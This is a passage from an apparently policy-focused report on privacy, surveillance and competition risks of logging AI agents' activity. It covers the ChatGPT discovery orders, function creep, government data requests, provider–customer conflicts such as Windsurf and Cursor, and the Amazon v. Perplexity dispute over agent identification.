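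OpenAI promised to store these chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI is fighting back The New York Times' data preservation demand*. The promise had an exception for legal obligations, so it couldn't protect users against a further court order. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld OpenAI's duty to keep the logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

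OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after it reached an agreement with the publishers. It still had to keep chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). A user's protection therefore depended partly on where they lived. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) shows that the order also covered content from its API, the service through which other businesses use its models. If the lawyer's agent had used one of those models that summer, the order might have covered its text.

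The publishers also wanted to read logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI (2025) had offered to find the relevant ones by searching for matching runs of words, which resembles the approved searches that Chan and colleagues describe. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

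Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the search wasn't enough because chats that contained none of the publishers' work could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. Wang thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a court order restricted how the parties could use it. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their text voluntarily, unlike the targets of a wiretap.

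Regulators would face the same problem with approved searches. A search for disputed laptop orders would miss every buyer who didn't notice a mistake, so a regulator might need a random sample as well.

Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that Wang later found OpenAI had removed far too much from the 20 million chats and told it to redo the work quickly. OpenAI may have been trying to protect its users, but it also stood to gain if its opponents received less evidence. That conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than the logs' owner de-identify them, or at least check the result.

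In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, which had only recently come to light (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). That brought the total to 108 million, more than five times the original sample. The publishers had first requested 120 million (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). Wang told the two sides to discuss how to de-identify these chats as well, in an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*). In July, the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the court to punish it. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy.

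The court therefore still required de-identification but greatly increased the quantity. A deployer can promise to restrict its own staff's access, but it can't control what a court will later order. A court can also forbid it to delete records that it promised users it would delete. The deployer would protect users better by collecting less, or by leaving the content with them and keeping only a hash of it. A court could still order the lawyer to produce her copy, but she would know about the demand and could contest it.

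### Leaks and onward sharing

Information can also reach people who were never meant to have it. Chan and colleagues warn about the deployer's internal list that links each ID to an account. A thief who stole the list could match names to the IDs in any shop or bank records they obtained. Even without the list, the times and details in an incident report might be enough to identify the user.

Companies can also share records deliberately. Two ChatGPT users have accused OpenAI of misleading them about privacy and letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). If courts accept that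 argument, access will be limited mainly by the terms of use, which few users read closely.

Encryption can't stop an authorised reader from copying what they see. A deployer could use contracts to forbid recipients from passing records on and require them to delete their copies by a certain date. It could also make different tiny changes to each recipient's copy to tell whose copy had leaked. These measures discourage careless sharing, but the lawyer's clients would gain little from knowing who had leaked their secrets.

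### Who audits the auditors?

An auditor who can open encrypted records has considerable power over the people in them. The independent records and transparency logs that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose help show whether a record is genuine, but they wouldn't reveal that an auditor had read a divorce lawyer's files out of curiosity.

To catch auditors who open records without approval, the system could log every time an auditor opened a record, and another body could compare the log with the approvals. The designers could also split the private key between the auditor and the adjudicator, so that neither could open a record alone. Splitting the key would slow down urgent investigations, and it would not prevent unapproved access if the two worked together.

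If every auditor needed another auditor to watch it, the chain would never end. Courts partly avoid this problem by relying on opponents who have reason to expose each other's mistakes. In the ChatGPT case, the publishers challenged OpenAI's redactions, OpenAI challenged the publishers' demands, and Stein reviewed Wang's orders.

The users, however, had no representative. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, objects that nobody asked or notified them. It refers to 20 million people, but the order covered 20 million chats, and one person may have written several. OpenAI argued for the users' privacy, but it was also trying to win a copyright case. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or representatives accountable to them decide how others may use their data. A trust couldn't have overruled Wang, but it could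 have argued for a smaller sample or better de-identification without a stake in the copyright claim.

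## Could these records be turned to state surveillance?

In the ChatGPT case, publishers went to court to obtain chats that OpenAI had stored for other reasons. A government could likewise find new uses for the records that agents leave. People usually call this function creep, the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the original ones.

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is properly for, which makes the change open to dispute. The system ends up doing a different kind of job, and nobody acknowledges that the change needs debate. According to *TILT seminar*, Tilburg University's announcement of a talk by Koops, this lack of acknowledgement separates function creep from innovation. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a company that has a system to control which workers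 may enter its grounds, and then uses it to track attendance.

Function creep differs from abuse and from openly legislated expansion, as some invented cases show.

| What happens to agents' records | What to call it |
|---|---|
| **A police officer looks up what his ex-wife's agent has bought** | Abuse: the rules stay the same and he breaks them |
| **A parliament debates and passes a law that lets tax inspectors search agents' purchases** | Open expansion: the purpose changes, but everyone can see it and object |
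| **The police ask a deployer for one record in a fraud case, then agree on a routine for all fraud cases, then use the routine for any offence** | Function creep: each step looks minor and may be lawful |

### Why agents' records are exposed

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to book a coach to a demonstration in the capital, buy paint for a banner and tell four friends where to meet. The deployer keeps a record of this activity for 90 days to handle complaints. The police could then get from the deployer what they would otherwise have had to get from the coach company, the paint shop and her phone company. The record would also show them why she was travelling.

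Chan and colleagues warn that if agents replace people in many activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. They add that governments may find agents easier to monitor than people, because everything an agent does goes through its deployer. Governments could also monitor agents through the companies that rent out computing power. Only a handful of companies dominate that market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

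Records in a common format are also easy to search. With the search tool that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for auditors, an official could list everyone whose agent had booked a coach to the capital for that Saturday. But a common format matters less than it used to. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Just Security essay critical of the Pentagon, points out that AI models can extract facts from untidy text that analysts once had to categorize by hand. Keeping agents' logs in inconsistent formats would therefore not protect anyone from this kind of search.

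Chan and colleagues expect that once agents have IDs, there will be pressure to attach more information about users to them, for instance because certain patterns of activity seem to go with abuse. They also note that governments could try to impose rules on particular agents. An official who could recognise the nurse's agent might be able to block its coach booking as well as see it.

Phone companies and search engines already hold revealing records, and states have watched demonstrators without AI agents. Just Security recounts that during the Vietnam war, a US Army programme used about 1,500 human agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Records of AI agents' activity would make such surveillance cheaper and more complete.

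### Three older systems

Two national identity numbers and a database of share trading show how such systems can grow, and how one of them shrank.

| System | Original purpose | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| **US Social Security number**, first issued in 1936 | To record workers' earnings and so calculate their benefits | In 1943 the president told federal agencies to use it for new numbering systems. The tax authority adopted it in the early 1960s. In 1976 Congress let states use it for taxes, welfare and driving licences |
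| **India's Aadhaar number**, first issued in 2010 | To give residents proof of identity, chiefly for claiming welfare | In 2017 the government required it for tax returns and told phone companies to link it to their customers' numbers. The Supreme Court struck down the phone rule in 2018. In 2019 Parliament let phone companies use it with the customer's consent |
| **US Consolidated Audit Trail**, ordered in 2012 | To let regulators reconstruct trading in shares and options after events such as the 2010 flash crash | In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped the plan to collect Social Security numbers and full birth dates. In 2025 it stopped requiring most individual investors' names, addresses and birth years |

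The Social Security number fits Koops's definition best. For years the card carried a notice that it was not for identification. Universities, hospitals and employers used the number anyway, because it was unique and nearly everyone had one. Nobody decided that the United States should have a national identity number. Congress tried to slow the spread of these uses with the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally stops public bodies from refusing people a benefit because they withhold the number. But the act let many existing uses continue, and in 1976 Congress allowed the states several more.

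Aadhaar expanded largely in the open, since the government announced most of the new uses and opponents challenged them in court. The litigation took about six years, and by then more than a billion people had enrolled.

Both numbers spread because it is cheaper for an organisation to adopt an existing identifier than to create its own. An agent identifier that changes with every chat saves organisations little, but one that follows a user's account across many services could be as tempting to adopt as a Social Security number. We can't tell from these two cases how often identifiers spread, because people remember them for having spread so far.

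The SEC, by contrast, removed identifying details from the audit trail after brokers, privacy campaigners and some of its own commissioners objected to a single database that could let a hacker or an official see what every American investor had traded. It replaced those details with a code, and regulators who need a name can ask the investor's broker. This is much like giving an agent a meaningless identifier and leaving the list of names with its deployer. But the brokers also had a financial motive, because they had to help pay for the database, and users of agents may not find such well-funded allies.

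### What governments ask AI companies for

OpenAI publishes how often governments ask for its users' data. The figures come from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Account details | Content, such as chats and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July–December 2024** | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| **July–December 2025** | 224 | 75 | 10 |
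| **January–June 2026** | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. ChatGPT gained many users in that time, which explains part of the increase. Anthropic reported far fewer requests, with none in the first half of 2025 and then two for content and 20 for account details in the second half.

These requests seem to have targeted individuals, since the 62 requests for which OpenAI disclosed content in the second half of 2025 covered 84 accounts. The companies also reject some requests or have no data to provide. Anthropic provided data for only seven of the 20 requests for account details, and OpenAI for one of ten emergency requests. The reports don't separate agents from chatbots, and they don't cover the many smaller deployers that build agents on these companies' models.

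### What the law protects

Under the third-party doctrine, a long-standing rule in American law, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not protect information that people give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the protection of chat histories held by AI companies may depend largely on how far that doctrine reaches.

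The Supreme Court has twice narrowed the third-party doctrine, the rule that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days of a person's location history from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a Virginia bank robbery had no suspect, so they used a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. The Court held in June, by six votes to three, that obtaining even a few hours of location data from Google was a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

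A search for every agent that booked a coach to the demonstration would resemble a geofence warrant, because it starts from an activity and works back to the people involved. The Court's reasoning therefore seems to apply to agents' records, which can reveal more than a few hours of locations. But a court might also say that the nurse chose to type her plans into a company's app. Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court, in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. It is not yet clear which reasoning courts will follow for agents.

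These rulings concern data that the government forces a company to hand over. According to Just Security, US agencies don't think the warrant requirement applies to data they buy. In 2020, reporters found that a military command had bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. If the coach company or the paint shop sold its records of agents' orders to a data broker, a government agency might be able to buy them without a warrant.

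### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Purchased data were central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI could assemble these scattered facts into a full picture of anyone's life.

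New technology can make data far more revealing even if the data and the rules governing it stay the same. This differs slightly from function creep. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) calls it "altered affordances" and treats it as a separate route to wider surveillance.

According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and the Pentagon refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, replied that the Pentagon doesn't engage in unlawful domestic surveillance, with or without AI. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard and said the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions.

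The dispute is only indirectly relevant to agents' records, because the Pentagon wasn't demanding Anthropic's own logs. But according to a report in *The Atlantic*, cited by The Decoder, the data for analysis could include people's chatbot queries, searches and card payments. Records of agents' actions would fit easily into such a collection.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence work, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different rule. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security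 work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle what it may do with the data it buys. A company's refusal also does little to protect the public when its competitors accept the contract.

### Why investigators want access

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) recounts that the Virginia robber escaped with $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed police little more than a man who seemed to be talking on a phone, but the location data led them to Okello Chatrie. An agent that makes scam calls might leave even fewer clues, since it has no face and its user could be abroad. If deployers kept no records or could refuse every request for them, victims would often have no way to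 find the person responsible.

Courts can also restrain the state. The rulings in *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* and the Aadhaar case went partly or wholly against governments. Some judges think the American courts have gone too far, and CyberScoop (2026) reports that dissenters in *Chatrie* predicted "seismic" consequences for the law on searches.

This is a good case for letting investigators obtain particular records when they have evidence of a crime, but a much weaker one for bulk access. The *Chatrie* ruling came seven years after the robbery. Judges can review only what somebody brings before them, and purchases of data may never reach them. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and eventually relied on a law about business records, Section 215 of the Patriot Act. A secret court approved this, and the public learned of it only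 in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the documents.

### How well the safeguards would work

A statute could restrict the use of agents' records to investigating harm that agents cause. The history of the Social Security number suggests that a later legislature could repeal the limit, but it would have to do so in public. The limit would also have to be precise. A 2024 US policy promised extra protection for "sensitive" data that agencies buy, but Just Security complains that the policy didn't say location data count as sensitive. Each agency may decide for itself. Scott, who directs surveillance oversight at the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to act. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up.

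Short retention protects people even from a future government that ignores today's rules, because nobody can misuse a record that no longer exists. India's Supreme Court cut the time for keeping records of Aadhaar identity checks from five years to six months. But deletion also destroys evidence of harms that emerge slowly, such as biased hiring. An agency can also prevent deletion if it acts in time, because US law lets it ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while it seeks a court order. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

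Police must justify a warrant to a judge, but the judge may approve too broad a search. According to *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, the trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the police had no grounds to suspect everyone in the warrant's search area, which was larger than 70,000 square metres. She still allowed the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A warrant for agents' records should therefore name a user or a particular agent where possible. A warrant covering everyone who used an agent to book a coach to a demonstration would expose many innocent people in the search for one offender.

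Decentralised custody means leaving records with users instead of a central company. Google announced in 2023 that it would change how it stored location data, so that it would eventually be unable to answer geofence warrants. This is stronger protection than a promise to refuse, and a deployer could likewise leave its agents' finished records with users. But the deployer would still handle the nurse's instructions while her agent was working, so a government might order it to copy them as they arrived. Honest investigators would also lose the central record, and a scammer would delete his own copy.

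A data trust acting for users could refuse to sell their records to a broker, which would close one route by which a government could get them without a warrant. It could also challenge a broad request, which the nurse could hardly do if she never heard about it. It would still have to obey a valid court order, and a government could put pressure on the trustees as easily as on a company.

Counts of requests are easy to publish, and they have already revealed the steep rise at OpenAI. But US law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges. OpenAI's figure for the second half of 2025 was "0-249", which could mean none or more than all its other content requests combined. Counts can also hide how much each request covers. In 2013, a single order under Section 215 covered every call on one of Verizon's business networks. A later Just Security article argues that public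 knowledge of the collection's scale helped to end that programme. Reports on requests for agents' records should therefore also count the people affected and the requests that searched for an activity instead of a named person.

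## What do model providers learn about the businesses that use their models?

A model provider receives much of the information in agents' records through its normal business, while a government has to demand or buy those records. The provider may also compete with the customers who send it this information.

Suppose a small company sells shopkeepers an agent that checks a lease before they sign it. The company's lawyers have written 30 pages of instructions on what to look for, and notes on 600 clauses that often cause trouble for tenants. For each lease, the agent's software picks out the relevant notes and sends them, with the instructions and the lease, to a large AI company's model. The model may ask the software to look up a court ruling before it writes its advice.

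### What each company sees

| Information | Model provider | Lease company |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | The instructions, the lease and whichever notes the software sends | All of these, and the rest of the notes |
| **Tool calls** | Searches that the model asks for, and the results it receives | These, and anything its software does without the model |
| **Volumes** | The number, size and timing of requests | The same, and how many customers it has and what they pay |
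| **Failures** | Errors, refusals and repeated attempts | These, and its customers' complaints and refunds |
| **Other businesses' use of the model** | Yes | No |
| **Changes to the model** | Yes | Only what the provider discloses |

The lease company knows more about its own customers, but only the provider can compare the company with every other business that uses the model. For example, the provider could notice that requests about leases had grown tenfold in six months while requests about wills had hardly changed.

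Today, a provider may delete the text it processes after a few weeks or never store it. It may also struggle to link separate requests from the same agent, a problem Anthropic had in its study of tool calls.

A logging duty could remove both limits. If the law made the provider keep every request for six months and file it under a shared trace identifier, the provider could reconstruct each step of how the lease agent works. It would also have a legal reason to keep text that its contract might otherwise require it to delete.

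### How a provider could use this information

The provider could copy a product it saw succeeding. Any competitor can buy the lease agent and study its advice, but the provider would also have the instructions and many of the notes, and might see which clauses the agent handled badly. The provider's own assistant could then steer shopkeepers towards the copy. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers in this way, much as large platforms favour their own products.

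Customers' work could also improve the provider's models. When the agent misses a clause that lets the landlord end the lease early, the company's software might send the lease back to the model with a lawyer's correction. Thousands of such corrections, which the lease company would have paid for, would make valuable training material. Even if the provider never trained on them, its staff could learn from them that the model misreads such clauses and write their own examples to fix the problem.

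Finally, the provider could use the information to bargain. Suppose the lease company checks 50,000 leases a month at 40 euros each, and pays the provider 100,000 euros of the 2 million it takes in. The provider can estimate the number of leases from the requests and find the price on the company's website, so it can work out that doubling its charge would take only another 5% of the customer's revenue. The lease company can't make a similar estimate of the provider's costs.

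The provider might also see how closely the company has tailored its instructions to one model, and so how hard it would be to switch. But if the provider raises its prices too far, its customers have a reason to switch despite the effort.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Model providers have already restricted business customers in two disputes over programming tools. Windsurf and Cursor both let programmers choose among AI models from different companies, some of which sold their own programming tools.

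Anthropic released its own programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. When it launched its Claude 4 models that spring, it gave Cursor and several other tools direct access but left out Windsurf, which had to use a more cumbersome and expensive route, Techzine reported. In June, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The takeover then fell through, and Google and the AI company Cognition divided Windsurf between them, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

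In August 2026, SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and not supply it with future models (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It proposed 12 November as the final date, the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. The market research firm IDC (2026) saw the decision as a use of model access to compete, which could help OpenAI's own programming agent, Codex.

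Neither provider cited usage data as a reason, and these accounts don't prove that it played a part. News of both takeovers was public, so the providers didn't need a customer's records to learn about them. But the accounts don't rule out the use of such data, because a customer can't see what a provider's staff have looked up. The release of Claude Code is weak evidence of copying, since OpenAI had already been working with Cursor for about two years and the demand for such tools was publicly known.

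Control over supply gave both providers considerable power even without private data. How much that power can hurt a customer depends on the customer's alternatives. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic kept supplying it even though Cursor's new owner develops a rival model, Grok. Kaplan's objection to supplying a competitor evidently wasn't absolute. IDC suggests Anthropic may have valued its access to SpaceX's computing power. The lease company would have nothing comparable to offer.

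### Does European competition law cover model providers?

The European Union has dealt with a similar conflict of interest in online shopping, but its measures don't currently apply to a company merely because it serves an AI model.

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there. In 2019 the European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon's use of the sellers' private data, and in 2020 it took the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in the French and German markets. The case ended in December 2022, when the Commission made Amazon's promises legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). Amazon agreed not to use sellers' non-public data for its own retail business. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public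 data usage by EU Commission* notes that this promise covers totals as well as individual sellers' figures.

The parallel with the lease company is close, because Amazon supplied a service to businesses, saw their private data and competed with them. But the promises bind only Amazon. Competition Intelligence's *European Commission accepts commitments from Amazon to end marketplace and Buy Box* (2022) explains that the Commission accepted them under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003. That procedure closes a case without deciding whether the company broke the law. In a similar case against a model provider, the Commission would first have to show that the provider was dominant, which could be difficult while tools such as Cursor offer models from several companies.

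The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms, doesn't require proof of dominance. It imposes duties on companies the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" for particular services. When a gatekeeper competes with its business users, Article 6(2) bars it from using non-public data that they or their customers generate on its service. Mondaq's *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* gives the example of a marketplace that trains its own AI sales functions on sellers' data, and adds that the businesses' consent wouldn't make this lawful.

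Such a rule would suit the lease company, but the Act applies only to listed types of service. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* points out that generative AI isn't one of them. According to Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA*, the Commission has left open whether to treat AI services as virtual assistants, which are on the list, or to create a new category. The virtual assistant category would fit a consumer chatbot better than a model that businesses build into their own products.

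Cloud computing is on the list, and many businesses get their models through a cloud company. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for their cloud services, AWS and Azure, even though neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds. One reason it gave was that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that a decision was in draft. The Commission still hadn't confirmed one on 6 December, although unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect it (Pritchard, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, 2026).

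If the Commission goes ahead, the two companies will have six months to comply. The lease company could then argue that Article 6(2) protects prompts it sends to a model through Azure, because the article also covers services provided together with the main one. The Commission hasn't said whether it agrees. In any case, the duty would apply to Microsoft, and wouldn't help a business that bought access directly from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

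### What could protect the lease company

For now, the lease company would depend mostly on its contract. Chan and colleagues found, in documents from 2023, that cloud providers were offering some customers a guarantee not to train any AI system on their data. But a ban on training alone would still let the provider's product managers read the instructions or count the leases. A clause modelled on Amazon's promises would be stronger, because it would forbid the provider from using the data, including totals, to compete with the customer. The lease company would still have trouble finding out whether the provider had complied.

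Under zero retention, the provider deletes the text as soon as the model has answered, which leaves much less to misuse. The provider would still know how much each business uses the model, because it has to bill for it. A court could also order the provider to stop deleting the text, as happened to OpenAI in the copyright case.

A provider can let one team read customers' text for a specific purpose and keep it from the teams that set prices or design products, though senior managers oversee all of these teams. Software can enforce part of this separation by leaving out rare patterns of use, as Anthropic's analysis did. That would hide one company's unusual method, but not a sharp rise in lease checking across 200 companies.

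If overseers want records, the law could require the lease company, rather than the provider, to keep them. The provider might keep only a request number, the model's version and a hash of the text, so that an investigator could later check the lease company's copy. An independent record keeper could hold an encrypted copy in case the lease company lost its own or refused to produce it. This arrangement would serve investigators about as well as a log at the provider and give the provider little new information about its customer's business.

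The provider's computers would still have to process the text. To keep its staff from reading the text during processing, the provider could run the model inside a protected area of a chip. The lease company's software would first check an attestation of what was running there, then encrypt the lease so that only that protected area could decrypt it. This protection depends on the chip's maker and on someone having inspected the software. The lease company could instead download a model and run it on its own machines, and the model's developer would see nothing.

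### The provider's need to see abuse

Providers have a good reason to resist some of these measures. A customer that claims to check leases might be using the model to write fraudulent ones, and a provider that couldn't read anything would have no way to tell. In its decision on Cursor, OpenAI cited a "new level of accountability" for the use of its next model, Astra. It also said that it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they keep to its terms.

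Real-time monitoring can meet much of this need without a permanent log, as in the no-logging offers that Chan and colleagues describe. The monitoring software could run inside the protected area and release only suspicious requests. But a fraudster can divide a scheme into requests that each look harmless, or spread it over ten accounts and several weeks. The provider would need some stored history to detect that.

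The need to detect abuse is a reason to let a small security team keep text for a limited time and investigate suspicious accounts, but it doesn't justify giving that text to the people who decide which products to launch. A rule could therefore allow the provider to look for abuse but forbid it to use what it finds to compete.

### Changes the lease company can't see

The lease company also lacks information that the provider has. Suppose its agent finds the early-termination clause in 190 of 200 test leases on Monday, but in only 150 of the same leases on Thursday. The company can tell from its log that its own software and instructions haven't changed, but not whether the provider retrained the model, added a hidden instruction or adjusted a safety filter.

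The provider may not have documented the change, as happened with several versions of GPT-4. Meanwhile, the shopkeepers who signed bad leases will complain to the lease company.

The lease company could detect such a change quickly by running the same tests every day, but the tests would not explain it. Chan and colleagues suggest that activity logs could include updates to a model's weights. The provider could number each update and send the current number with every answer. The company could then match its failures to a particular update, and ask for the earlier version back or warn its customers.

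In a dispute over who should compensate the shopkeepers, though, the provider would hold the decisive record and have a motive to alter it. It could guard against suspicion of tampering by registering a hash of each entry in a transparency log when it records the entry.

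## Do identifier requirements restrict competition and users' choice?

Websites gain power over agents once they can recognise them. Suppose a retired teacher with failing eyesight orders her groceries through an agent because the supermarket's website works badly with her screen reader. She runs the agent on her own computer, using free software and a downloaded model. As long as the supermarket can't tell her agent from a person using a browser, it has to treat the two alike.

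If every agent identified itself, the supermarket could refuse the teacher's agent, slow it down or add £2 to each order. It could also accept only agents deployed by companies it had approved. The teacher would then have to let one of those companies see her shopping, or go back to a website she can hardly use.

Such approvals could entrench large deployers. A shop has most reason to approve agents that many of its customers use, and customers have most reason to choose an agent that many shops accept. A new deployer would have few users and few approvals. A supermarket with its own shopping agent would also have a motive to refuse approval to rival agents.

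However, identifiers could also lead websites to admit more agents. A website that can't tell a careful agent from a spammer's may block everything that looks automated. An identifier would give a small, well-run deployer a way to earn trust.

### A separate channel for agents with IDs

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that IDs could create a separate digital channel for trusted agents. If IDs make dealings more reliable, users may want their agents to deal only with other agents that have IDs. As more agents get IDs, those without them would have fewer agents to deal with. Users may then have to accept IDs, along with the tracking and influence they allow, to avoid being shut out. Chan and colleagues consider the channel's overall effect unclear.

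This exclusion could happen without anyone ordering it. If the supermarket's delivery agent, the pharmacy's agent and the plumber's agent each stopped answering agents without IDs, the teacher would lose access to all three, even if each business's decision was sensible on its own.

People who run their own agents are most at risk from identifier requirements. Chan and colleagues warn that they could be locked out of services or forced to use a deployer. The teacher might ask her nephew's approved agent to place her order, since people can lend IDs or pass on what they buy. But her nephew might hesitate, because her mistakes would count against his agent.

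### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A lawsuit over shopping on Amazon shows how closely recognizing AI agents is connected to refusing them. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for its user. Judge Milan Smith recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use Amazon's store.

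Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet's string didn't show when the Assistant was active. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. User-agent strings are easy to fake, unlike signed identifiers, but one that disclosed the Assistant would have been enough for Amazon to block it.

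Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Amazon noticed the Assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the Assistant, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet got round the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to do this.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud Abuse Act* (2025), demanded that Perplexity be transparent about its agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent did in customers' accounts. Someone could accept the first demand and reject the second, but in practice transparency about the agent gives Amazon the means to enforce its limits.

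Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed in its case against Perplexity. She saw strong evidence that Perplexity had used Comet to enter customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She counted as part of Amazon's loss the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. According to Search Engine Journal, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The Ninth Circuit appeals court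 paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who accesses a website when an agent shops?

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges took the clearest description of this from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

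Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store. Amazon replied that the Assistant chooses its own steps, following instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's.

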